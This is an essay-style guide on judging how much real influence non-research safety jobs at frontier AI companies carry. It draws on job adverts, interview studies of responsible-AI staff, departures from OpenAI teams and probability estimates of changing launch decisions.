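# How to judge the real influence of a non-research safety job before joining an AI company

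## Non-research safety jobs and what it means for one to have leverage

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. They employ researchers who study how to make models safer, and they also hire people to reduce harm from AI in other ways. These non-research safety jobs include writing rules for what customers may do with a model, enforcing those rules, checking products before launch, dealing with governments and reporting test results.

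People who take non-research safety jobs usually hope to change how the company acts, but they may not succeed. A job advertisement lists duties, and a candidate cannot tell from that list how much weight executives will give to the person who carries them out.

### The kinds of job

Public policy staff deal with governments, and product policy staff write the rules on what a product may do and for whom. One person can do both. Anthropic's *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026) advertises a Washington post whose holder is the company's main contact for regulators and also owns the rules on who gets the models' most sensitive cyber capabilities. OpenAI has advertised for a policy manager to turn cyber risk into product rules, enforcement guidance and launch decisions. For the matching biosecurity post, it wants someone who can draft access criteria and launch recommendations.

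Safeguards are the rules, filters, monitoring and enforcement that limit how people can misuse a released model. Much of the work is case by case. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) reviews flagged accounts for signs of hacking or malware writing, decides whether to act under the usage policy, and passes novel or severe cases to someone else. Colleagues on the same team write that policy, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*. In another post, Anthropic makes one person responsible for having the safety classifiers (automated filters that catch dangerous requests) ready on every platform when a model launches.

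A safety framework is a company's published document on which risks it tests for, what protections each level of risk requires and who decides. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, a job advert from July 2026, describes the work of running it. The programme manager records which obligations each model has triggered, collects the required reviews before each launch, and takes new versions of the policy through internal review and the board. This work overlaps with launch review. OpenAI, for example, has sought a safety programme manager to track safety reviews and risk tables as part of its launch process.

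Safety reporting produces the documents that outsiders read, above all the system card, which is the safety report a company publishes with a model. This work tends to be part of a broader job. OpenAI lists a job that combines work on system cards with safety research, and Anthropic's programme manager sees risk reports through to publication alongside many other duties.

Ethics jobs belong to what the industry calls responsible AI, which covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) analysed 79 job postings from 2020 to 2022 and interviewed 14 practitioners. They sorted the work into seven occupations, one of which, with 14 postings, was for people trained in law, philosophy or the social sciences. A typical task is an ethics or impact assessment of an AI system. Employers called them researchers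 but also wanted them to pass messages between the research, product, policy and legal teams.

### The decisions at stake

The company decisions that a person in one of these jobs might change are roughly these:

- whether to train a model, or to train it further
- whether staff may use it inside the company before release
- whether to release it, when, and whether to keep it available afterwards
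- who gets access, and to which capabilities
- which safeguards go with it
- how many staff and how much computing power go to making it safe
- what to tell the public and regulators about it

The jobs differ greatly in how closely they involve the decisions on this list. Anthropic's programme manager runs the processes around decisions on training and release. The cyber policy lead works on access. An enforcement analyst mostly decides about one account at a time, but Anthropic also asks its analysts to report gaps in the policy, and those reports might lead to a changed safeguard for every customer. Anthropic doesn't mention a say over staff numbers or computing power in any of these three adverts.

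### Leverage as a difference

Leverage is how much a company's decisions differ because a particular person holds a job, compared with what they would be if the job went to the next candidate or stayed empty. Suppose an analyst closes four hundred accounts in a month whose owners were writing malware. The work is useful, but the analyst has no leverage over those decisions if the next candidate would have closed the same accounts, and considerable leverage if the company would have left the job empty and the accounts open.

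People disagree about how much the runner-up for a job matters. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, plays the point down. It argues that a job offer is some evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the next person in line, and that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count for much. The guide makes this argument against people who excuse harmful work on the ground that someone else would do it anyway. The argument settles less about leverage, because a person can be quicker and clearer than the runner-up and still make the same recommendations the runner-up would have made.

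Leverage can also be negative. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours warns that someone who argues badly for caution may leave colleagues thinking the case for it is weak.

### Where leverage comes from

There are four sources of it: formal power, a required step in a process, control of information, and personal trust.

A school trip can involve all four kinds of influence. The head teacher has formal power because she can cancel the trip. The school secretary can't cancel it, but she holds a required step, because the coach doesn't leave until she has a signed consent form for every child. The teacher who visited the campsite last month controls information. Nobody else has seen the river beside it, so what he includes in his note or leaves out shapes what the head decides. Then the forecast turns bad the night before, and the head calls a retired colleague whose judgement she trusts. He has no post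 at the school, but he may have more influence that evening than anyone who works there.

Each source of leverage can fail. Formal power in AI companies ranges from a right to comment to a veto, but it can go unused, or someone more senior can override it. A required step can become a form that people fill in after the real discussion is over. Executives can ask someone else for the information the job provides, or decline to read it. Leverage that depends on trust between two people ends when one of them leaves.

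Most real jobs combine several sources of leverage, and the verbs in a job advert often show which ones. Anthropic's programme manager is expected to pull reviews together, surface gaps early and write decision memos. This makes the role a required step and gives it a good deal of control over information. But when a launch needs a decision, the programme manager's duty is to make sure that "policy owners are looped in", so others make the decision. The cyber policy lead is expected to "own" the access policy, which suggests some formal power but leaves open who can overrule the lead when a large customer wants access.

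### Four conditions for changing a decision

One person can change an important decision only if the company consults them before deciding, they judge the issue differently from whoever would probably have held the job instead, and the people with authority act on their advice.

Suppose an AI company has a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and a product policy manager thinks only vetted security firms should have it for the first two months. If the sales team has already promised the model to ordinary customers, she is too late to change the decision, and her task becomes writing the explanation. If she is in time, the executives may listen to her and still release it widely. Even if they agree with her, a rival may have released an equally capable model the week before, in which case the restriction prevents little harm.

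The condition about the replacement is the easiest to overlook because nothing about doing the job brings it to mind. The manager who wins the argument feels that she changed the outcome, even if any competent cyber specialist would have made the same argument and won. She has leverage to the extent that she knows something the runner-up for her job did not, or would press an objection that the runner-up would have dropped.

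All four conditions must hold at once, so the chance of changing any one decision is the product of four chances, which can be low even when each is fairly high. Strength in one condition does not make up for a gap in another. A required step ensures that a person is consulted, but not that anyone listens. Formal power makes an objection binding, but only if the person hears of the problem in time. Trust can help with both problems, but a newcomer has not had time to earn it. 80,000 Hours advises staff who want to be heard to spend almost all their working time doing their own job well, because criticism usually carries far more weight when it comes from a high performer.

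### Why titles, salaries and missions are poor evidence

In December 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was hiring a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. Preparedness is OpenAI's name for its work on severe risks, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the vacancy himself. OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness*, the advert for the post, says the holder will own the preparedness strategy "end-to-end" and ensure that test results "directly inform launch decisions". But executives could read those results and launch regardless. On the four conditions, the wording gives some reason to expect that the holder will be consulted, but none to expect that anyone will heed the results.

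Pay is no better a guide to leverage. Anthropic offers $285,000 to $330,000 both to the cyber policy lead, who owns the access rules, and to the enforcement analyst, who applies rules that others wrote and escalates the hard cases. It offers the programme manager $190,000 to $235,000, though it calls that job "one of the most consequential program management roles" it has. Salary seems to track the cost of hiring someone who knows cybersecurity as well as policy or abuse work, rather than the job's leverage.

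The same job title can cover different responsibilities at different times. In January 2026, Anthropic advertised for a *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, seeking "a pragmatic generalist" to add capacity to the team's existing work. By July, an advert with the same title asked for at least eight years of experience in high-stakes compliance or governance programmes, and the person hired would be responsible for the operations behind the policy. The job may have grown, or these may have been two different jobs.

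The stated mission is even weaker evidence of leverage, at least for a candidate choosing between jobs at one company. Anthropic's 2026 adverts for the programme manager, the policy lead and the analyst all open with the same paragraph about safe and beneficial AI, so that paragraph can't help a candidate tell which of these jobs have leverage.

Rismani and Moon had the same problem in their study, and did interviews because job postings "may not represent the reality of these roles".

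### Joining in order to influence a company

Many people take these jobs hoping to influence a frontier AI company's culture or decisions. 80,000 Hours says this "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, though influence can be a bonus for someone who expects to do good there in other ways. Its immediate reason is that complaining internally, blowing the whistle or resigning will often make no difference and could backfire.

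Other parts of the guide support this. People's views drift towards those of their colleagues, so a newcomer who thinks the company is careless may come to mind the carelessness less without having heard a good argument. Existing staff are mostly honest, but the company has in effect selected them for belief in its decisions, so they are a biased source for a candidate and probably hard for a dissenter to persuade. All these companies are also under heavy commercial pressure to build more powerful systems quickly, which pushes even the well-meaning ones towards similar behaviour.

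This advice is narrower than it may look. The same guide counts designing and running a company's policies for safe release among the roles with the highest potential impact. It distinguishes jobs in which the daily work itself reduces risk from jobs that a person takes in the hope of influencing everyone else. That distinction is clear for security staff who stop thieves from stealing a model, but much less clear for launch review or framework governance, where the daily work consists of trying to affect what the company decides. If a launch reviewer has no influence on launches, the job offers no other way to do good.

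The guide's advice also predates the events of 2025 and 2026. 80,000 Hours published the guide in June 2023 and last revised it substantially in August 2024, with a few later additions, such as a line on OpenAI's legal fight over nonprofit control continuing into 2025. For example, the guide praises Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for prompting imitators, but Anthropic comprehensively rewrote that policy in February 2026.

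In May 2026, Ben Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, discussed the question on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Your Biggest Lever*. His short answer was still that it's complicated. He thought most people cannot join a company they regard as reckless and make it better; they tend to quit after a couple of years. He also distrusted the conclusion that the most useful job happens to be at a famous, well-paid firm, because it is so convenient, and he wanted anyone who reaches it to have a concrete strategy. But he did not rule out joining, because the first few safety improvements at a careless company may be easy ones that nobody has bothered to make, so a handful of people inside could achieve a lot. He also found a world in which no worried person works at any leading company "pretty scary".

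A newer 80,000 Hours page, *What should you do next?*, is more encouraging. It credits people at frontier companies with "rare expertise and influence" and mentions dozens of current and former staff who have used it. That part of the page is for people who already have such jobs or expect to soon, so it does not contradict the older advice about whether to take one. Its named examples are also less encouraging than they first appear, because the two people it names had their listed influence after leaving OpenAI. Jade Leung led governance there and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo did policy research there and went on to found the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In the one example from inside a company, OpenAI employees raised concerns about its political activities, and it responded with clarifications and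 commitments, but 80,000 Hours does not mention what jobs those employees held.

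## How much influence such jobs have turned out to have

A candidate can first estimate a job's influence from how similar jobs have usually gone, then revise that estimate for the company making the offer. Researchers have interviewed or surveyed thousands of people who do responsible AI work in industry. Journalists have covered a handful of prominent safety posts at frontier AI companies, mostly when somebody left. Neither group measured influence directly, but their work is enough for a rough estimate.

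### What researchers have heard from responsible AI staff

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. They began with 45 papers they already knew, ran keyword searches in databases for computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers whose authors had studied industry staff directly, through interviews, surveys, workshops or similar methods.

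Nearly all the papers mention weak organisational support. In more than 120 of them, researchers reported that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. This complaint appears in both the earliest papers and those from 2025. Staff described understaffed teams, and deadlines and budgets that product or model developers had set without them. Some had time to check systems for bias only superficially. Researchers repeatedly found a particular shortage of policy, design and user-facing staff, whose jobs are the most similar to the non-research safety jobs discussed here. Three of the papers describe such posts as fragile or insecure where they do exist.

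The figure "120 of 161" means that about three-quarters of the research teams heard the complaint from at least one person, not that it applies to three-quarters of companies. Some teams also invited it. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) told interviewees that they were interested in organisational barriers and challenges. But leading questions are unlikely to explain a complaint that so many teams heard over six years from people in very different jobs. The reviewers also have no obvious motive to exaggerate it. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, and any influence from their employer would probably make their conclusions more favourable to companies.

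Deng and colleagues also report that leaders frequently push back when responsible AI work would cost the company money or delay a release. This narrower finding matters more to someone who hopes to affect launches, but they cite six papers for it, much less evidence than supports the general complaint about priorities.

### How agreement fails to become action

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff at large technology and consulting firms, and their accounts give some idea of why this happens. They mostly described the product teams they advised as friendly. One, given the pseudonym Sam, said nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams would answer, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

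Ali and colleagues explain this with decoupling, a term from the sociology of organisations for when daily work stops following formal policy. A head teacher can announce a new way of teaching, but she is not in the classroom during lessons. Similarly, an AI company can publish principles and hire people to promote them while still judging product managers, who control the schedule, by their launches.

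Timing made a large difference. Interviewees had good experiences when a team consulted them while still designing a product, because their suggestions could then change the product's direction. But many teams came to them only after training a model and shortly before deploying it, when acting on any serious suggestion meant rushing or missing a deadline.

Company targets also caused trouble, because product teams were judged on revenue or monthly users and asked the ethics staff for equally hard numbers. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that slowing the product down would save more money than it lost, and he never saw any while he was there. In a case like this, the default is to carry on, so anyone who wants a change has to meet a standard of evidence that the launch did not have to meet.

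Reorganisations were another problem. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Interviewees had little formal power, so they got things done largely through trust and personal relationships, and they lost much of their influence whenever the company moved people around.

Earlier interviews suggest that many people doing this work never had a mandate. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). They excluded people whose jobs were purely research, which makes the sample unusually relevant here. Fourteen worked on their responsible AI projects alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Most described companies that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. Several said colleagues listened to their concerns because they were senior, which is discouraging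 for a newcomer.

When Rakova and colleagues presented early findings from their interviews at a conference workshop, several of the groups there wanted people at many levels of a company to have the power to stop an AI system without being overruled. The interviewees had nothing close to that power.

Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that the client or employer did not implement. The figure counts auditors, not recommendations, so it would include an auditor who made fifty recommendations and saw one ignored. The survey shows that being ignored is a normal experience in the profession, but not how often it happens.

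Some people did succeed. One interviewee very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. Others found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person was in the room. Rakova and colleagues heard of several cases in which volunteers investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release, and their findings led the company to set up a full-time team. Those volunteers had no influence under their job descriptions. They did the work unpaid, and some risked their own promotion.

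### Signs of improvement, and the force of law

Conditions have improved in some ways since 2019. Deng and colleagues found that staff outside responsible AI teams increasingly see the subject as important. In one study, a researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, when they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Companies have created specialised jobs, written internal policies, and turned improvised checks into regular procedures. A few include documentation in employees' performance targets.

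Most of this is evidence of more activity. That makes it more likely that someone will consult the responsible AI staff before a launch, but it shows little about whether executives then do anything differently. Deng and colleagues note that review boards for algorithms remain fairly rare, and that existing boards often lack clear authority or resources. Practitioners worried that their new procedures would become box-ticking.

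Staff seem to find regulation their most useful argument with leaders. They present the work as a condition of operating in a regulated market, which executives find harder to postpone than an appeal to ethics. Even a law that has not yet taken effect can help, because companies hire and write policies to prepare for it. The argument works best where a legal or compliance department already has the executives' attention. Rakova and colleagues heard of a similar argument in 2019, when some practitioners would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out about a problem. Ali and colleagues argue in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief on their own interviews, that regulation could give leaders a reason to put ethics first and protect the staff who raise it.

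The support for this is again thin. Deng and colleagues cite six papers for the power of regulation, but those papers mostly record what practitioners believe has worked. There is also contrary evidence from finance, hiring and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply. Researchers found companies in these fields that had made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave it to anyone with the right expertise. Deng and colleagues compare this with older research on American discrimination law. Employers responded to that law by creating personnel procedures, which courts accepted as evidence of good faith, but treatment of employees did not necessarily change.

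A legal duty probably does more to get a safety employee consulted than to get their advice followed. If a job exists because of a specific law with penalties, a candidate can start with a somewhat higher estimate of its influence than if it depends on a voluntary policy.

### How well this carries over to frontier AI companies

Very few of the 161 studies examine the companies that post this kind of advert. Most concern older machine learning, such as systems that score loan applications, and Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Participants are typically machine learning engineers, responsible AI specialists or designers, while policy, legal and compliance staff are underrepresented.

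The studies' methods also limit what they can show about influence. Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, and ran controlled experiments in only two. An interview can reveal whether a person feels ignored, but not how much leverage she has, which is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done with someone else in the job. She may also underestimate her effect, because a product manager who expects her to object may drop a bad idea before she hears of it.

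It is not clear whether these jobs have more or less influence at frontier companies than elsewhere. Deng and colleagues found that startups support this work even less than large technology companies do, because they are under pressure to survive and move fast, and several frontier companies still move that fast. On the other hand, most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in 2019 could only hope for a required review before each release, and frontier companies now promise something similar in their published safety frameworks. I would not trust either consideration enough to change the estimate much.

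### What became of some prominent posts

Public records of individual posts exist mainly for OpenAI, whose departures attract the most coverage.

Miles Brundage, a senior advisor at OpenAI, led its AGI Readiness team. His job was to tell executives and the board how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the rest of the team into other groups. He said he had already given the executives and the board much of his advice, but what they did with it is not public.

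Some of his projects went to a new team, Mission Alignment, under Joshua Achiam. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026) describes the team's purpose as keeping the company's models safe, trustworthy and in line with human values. That is a very broad task for a small group, and OpenAI had six or seven people to reassign when it dissolved the team in February 2026. The team had lasted 16 months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation and made Achiam its chief futurist. In July he announced that he was leaving.

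OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had an even shorter stay, from August 2025 to late July 2026. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026) describes her work as covering ethical approaches to model development, how people interact with AI, and debates about machine consciousness. She was the company's only dedicated ethicist, and OpenAI had not replaced her when the news came out in August. *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that several research teams share responsibility for AI ethics, so it has no single owner or team.

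It may be sensible for nobody in a company to own ethics, but it is then odd to have a head of ethics. A candidate for such a post would want to know exactly what she would be in charge of. Bakalar may have persuaded many researchers in private, but she seems to have had less authority than her title suggested.

Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, moved to an advisory role in 2023 after a year and a half in the job, citing family reasons. The Decoder credits him with a significant part in the wider discussion of regulation and responsibility after ChatGPT's launch, but does not link him to any particular decision at OpenAI.

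It is unclear whether OpenAI's Preparedness team still exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Seven months earlier, OpenAI was offering $555,000 a year for work in this area.

The short life of a team or job is weaker evidence of low influence than it seems, because a team can change a decision in its first month and its work can continue after its members move elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell from Willner's departure whether he had won any arguments. But the interviews about reorganisations suggest that staff lose something each time, especially those whose influence came from knowing the right people. The projects that moved from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment lost that second team too within a year and a half.

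### A policy that rivals seem to have copied

Writing Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 is the best candidate for a job that had more influence than anyone advertised. The staff who wrote it were setting rules for one company, but according to 80,000 Hours, the policy "seems to have influenced" two competitors to create similar structures within the following year. OpenAI created its Preparedness work, and Google DeepMind created its Frontier Safety Framework.

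The 80,000 Hours guide hedges the claim and offers little evidence for it beyond the order of events. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have been responding to the same governments and outside researchers as Anthropic, in which case they might have written similar policies anyway. The guide doesn't name the people who wrote Anthropic's policy. If founders or senior researchers did most of the writing, a newly hired policy manager can infer little from the case about how much influence she would have.

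It is also influence on documents. A rival that adopts a framework has promised to test its models in certain ways, but that doesn't establish whether it will hold back a model. Even the original text was open to revision, as Anthropic comprehensively rewrote it in February 2026, after two and a half years.

Still, it is the clearest example of a kind of influence that the interview studies mostly miss. Someone who writes the first document of its type has no template to follow, so the runner-up for the job would probably have written something different. Other companies can then copy the document with little effort. Someone who later administers the same policy may do harder work but has less chance of this kind of influence. Candidates should therefore ask whether a job involves drafting something new, since such a job usually has about as much influence as a typical one but could have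 much more.

### The posts side by side

The table lists these posts and one from Meta, where Bakalar worked for nearly six years and served as chief ethicist before joining OpenAI. For comparison, it also includes two technical teams at OpenAI, Superalignment and Safety Systems. OpenAI announced Superalignment in 2023 to research how to control very capable future systems, and promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Johannes Heidecke led Safety Systems until he left during the reorganisation of July 2026.

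For most rows, "advertised" means how the company or the press described the post, because no job advert is available. A verdict of "more" or "less" is relative to that description.

| Post or team | What was advertised | A decision it is shown to have changed | How long it lasted | How it ended | Influence compared with the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: authors of the first Responsible Scaling Policy | Rules for Anthropic's own models | Two rivals' adoption of similar frameworks, probably | First version 2023; comprehensive rewrite February 2026 | The policy continues in new form | More, tentatively |
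| OpenAI: AGI Readiness | Advice to executives and the board | None shown | Ended October 2024 | Leader resigned; staff moved to other teams | As advertised, since it promised only advice |
| OpenAI: Mission Alignment | Keeping models safe, trustworthy and in line with human values | None shown | 16 months | OpenAI dissolved it and reassigned staff | Unknown |
| OpenAI: head of ethics | Leadership on AI ethics | None shown | Under a year | Holder left; no replacement in August 2026 | Less, judging by authority |
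| OpenAI: head of trust and safety (Willner) | Leadership of trust and safety | None shown | A year and a half | Holder became an adviser, for family reasons | Unknown |
| OpenAI: Preparedness | Test results that inform launch decisions | None shown for a named person | Disputed | The Financial Times reported its end; OpenAI says it remains | Unknown |
| Meta: chief ethicist (Bakalar) | Ethics in products such as Facebook and Instagram | None shown | Nearly six years at the company | Holder moved to OpenAI | Unknown |
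| Comparison, research: OpenAI's Superalignment | Control of future systems, with a fifth of computing power | None shown | 2023 to May 2024 | Both leaders left; OpenAI dissolved it | Less |
| Comparison, research: OpenAI's head of Safety Systems (Heidecke) | Model safety work and tests for dangerous capabilities | None shown | Two years | Holder left in a reorganisation | Unknown |

An advisory job matches its advert once someone gives the advice, whether or not anyone acts on it. This is why the verdict on AGI Readiness is "as advertised", though that may seem generous. A candidate who assumed that advising executives meant changing their minds can still be disappointed, which is a good reason to look for what an advert leaves out.

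### Why the table gives no success rate

Of the seven non-research posts in the table, one turned out to have more influence than advertised, one had less, one had as much as advertised, and four are unknown. This doesn't show that one such job in seven exceeds its description, because nobody knows how many jobs of this kind have existed.

Suppose there have been 100 such jobs at leading AI companies since 2023. One is known to have had more influence than its description suggested, and two are known not to have. The influence of the other 97 is unknown, so the share with more influence than described could be anywhere from 1% to 98%. Adding a few more famous departures to the known cases would hardly narrow this range.

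The missing cases also differ from the ones in the table, because reporters notice heads of department more than enforcement analysts, and resignations more than launch reviews that go well. Five of the seven posts are at OpenAI. The table doesn't cover Google, Microsoft or xAI, so it provides no evidence about jobs there.

Successes are especially hard to see from outside. If a manager talks her colleagues out of releasing a feature, there is no release to report, and a confidentiality agreement may stop her from describing it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* points out that outsiders do not know how often a launch changed because somebody inside raised a concern. It also reports that OpenAI moved parts of its testing into more isolated environments and considered tighter limits on access because it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the highest level of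 concern for cyber capabilities. Some employees presumably argued for this, and one of them may have been decisive, but the article does not identify that person.

Failures can go unreported just as successes can, since an analyst whose memo nobody reads doesn't usually make the news. So the unseen cases can't simply be counted as successes, and the reported ones could either overstate or understate how much influence these jobs have. Interviews with insiders leave similar gaps. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who refused cited confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

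The durations in the table are misleading in a more predictable way, because they make such posts look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose a company created ten safety posts in January 2024. Four ended after a year and made the news, and six are still running in October 2026. The ten have lasted just over two years on average so far, and that average is still rising, but someone who looked only at the four that ended would conclude that such posts last a year. Candidates should expect a real risk that the company will reorganise their team within a year or two, but they shouldn't treat 16 months as the normal lifespan of a post.

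### Turning this into a starting estimate

There is no usable success rate, so the starting estimate has to come from the separate conditions for changing a decision. The figures below are guesses that fit the interviews, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose a new product policy manager wants to change decisions that would cost money or delay a launch. There is a 50% chance that the company consults her in time, since late consultation is common, and a 30% chance that she judges the issue differently from the person who would otherwise have the job. If both happen, there is a 30% chance that executives act on her advice. Multiplying these gives a 4.5% chance that she changes any given decision, or about one decision in twenty-two.

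Executives might agree 80% of the time to small requests, such as a clearer warning or an extra test that fits the schedule. Her chance of making a difference then rises to only 12%, because the runner-up would have made most of the same requests.

Suppose fifteen costly decisions come up in her first eighteen months. If they are independent, she has about a 50% chance of changing at least one. But they are probably not independent, because the same executives make most of them. In the extreme case, 30% of companies always act on such advice and the rest never do. Her chance of changing at least one decision is then about 91% at a company that always acts on it and zero at the others. A candidate who can't tell which kind of company has made the offer has about a 27% chance.

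Real companies fall between these extremes, and the figures don't account for whether a changed decision prevents any harm. Still, the calculation is a reason to treat the starting estimate as tentative. Most of the difference between a 27% chance and a 91% chance comes from how executives treat unwelcome advice, which a candidate can investigate before accepting the job.

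## Tracing the reporting line

Before a candidate can learn how executives treat unwelcome advice, she needs to know which executive would hear hers and how many managers it would pass through first. She can find out by tracing the reporting line, the chain of managers from a job up to the chief executive or the board. Companies don't always make it public. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI didn't name the executive in charge of its work on severe risks until August 2026, when it was disputing a news report.

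### Drawing the chain

Starting from a decision is easier than starting from the job. The candidate picks a decision she hopes to change, such as whether to release a model before the testers have finished, and writes down who makes it at the top of a page. She writes the advertised job at the bottom and fills in the names and titles of the managers in between. The word "safety" in the advert won't tell her where the job sits, because a company can have several safety groups. Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, has described separate groups there for safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations, with about 200 people in all, according to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

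She then draws a reporting chain for the people likely to be on the other side of the argument, such as the product manager who wants the launch. The lowest manager who appears in both chains will settle most of their disagreements. Suppose a hospital pharmacist thinks a surgeon prescribes too many opioids. If both work for the head of surgery, she can settle the matter that afternoon without telling anyone above her. If the pharmacist works for a chief pharmacist instead, the dispute may have to go up to the medical director. That takes longer, but the head of surgery can't end the dispute alone.

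An objection can also stop at any manager on the way up. Suppose three managers stand between a launch reviewer and the chief executive, and each passes on an unwelcome objection 70% of the time. Roughly 34% of the objections reach the chief executive (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the reviewer also has a separate route to a board member that works 30% of the time, roughly 54% reach someone at the top. The 70% and 30% are invented, and the calculation assumes the two routes fail independently, which is optimistic if the board gets its information from the same managers. Some objections should stop early, since a chief executive can't rule on every test.

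### What to note at each link

The candidate should find out what earns each manager a bonus or a promotion. A manager whose bonus depends on release dates has a reason to soften an objection before passing it on, and may do so without bad faith.

A candidate should also find out who decides her pay and promotion. Some jobs have two managers, one who writes the performance review and another who directs part of the daily work. If a policy specialist spends her week with the safeguards team but the head of government affairs writes her review, she will probably defer to government affairs when the two disagree.

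People outside a safety employee's reporting line may have the power to remove her. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers a week after its security team had questioned them and examined their phones. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives both accounts. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a candidate can ask who besides her manager may start such an investigation and who reviews the result.

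A second line goes to the board without passing through her own managers. In May 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board on critical safety decisions, and Kolter became its chair that September. A committee like this helps an employee only if someone below the top executives can speak to it, preferably without those executives in the room. Its membership can also change quickly. Of the five senior specialists from OpenAI's staff on the original committee, only two still had similar jobs there by April 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

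Outside assessors may offer another route. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would work as "embedded assessors". Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the arrangement to deepen. For now, an employee without approval can't use this route privately. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, except for some categories, such as the design of its models.

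The candidate should find out when the company consults the person in the job. A manager may say "early" and mean a month before launch, so the candidate will learn more by asking when the previous person in the job first heard about each of the last three models, and what the company could still change at that point.

### OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice-president of research to vice-president of research and safety. Zeff reported the change for Wired and wrote that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

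This may have been a smaller change than it appeared. According to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a weak source relaying The Information's reporting, safety was already under Chen by April. If so, safety had lost its separate line to the top before July, and the reorganisation added one more manager between the head of safety and the chief executive. Glaese also had safety experience, having been OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Heidecke's reasons for leaving are not public, so it would be a mistake to count his exit as a protest.

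Chen argued in his memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is a serious argument, and it fits the complaints about late consultation in the interviews with responsible AI staff. Shorter release cycles also leave less time for a final check to find problems. TNW adds that a central risk team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on.

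Critics reply that a safety team inside research is less independent and so has less power to delay or block a product, The Next Web reports. If Glaese manages both the people who want to train a model further and the people who want to test it first, she can settle their dispute before Chen hears of it. Even if she settles it well, the chief executive receives one recommendation from research and safety together, and may not learn that anyone objected.

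Chen's argument is about whether the company consults safety staff in time, and the critics' is about whether anyone with authority then acts on their advice, so both could be right. The starting estimate above gave a 50% chance of timely consultation and a 30% chance that executives then act on costly advice, or a 15% chance of both. If integration raises the first figure to 80%, safety staff are more likely to change a decision than before as long as the second stays above about 19%. This assumes that they still judge issues differently from the researchers around them, which may get harder once they share a manager and a deadline.

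OpenAI's internal records could largely settle the matter. If Chen is right, safety staff now see models earlier and change training plans more often than before July. Safety staff would also win fewer arguments that could delay a launch if the critics are right. The most useful records would show which objections Glaese rejected and whether any of them still reached the chief executive or the board.

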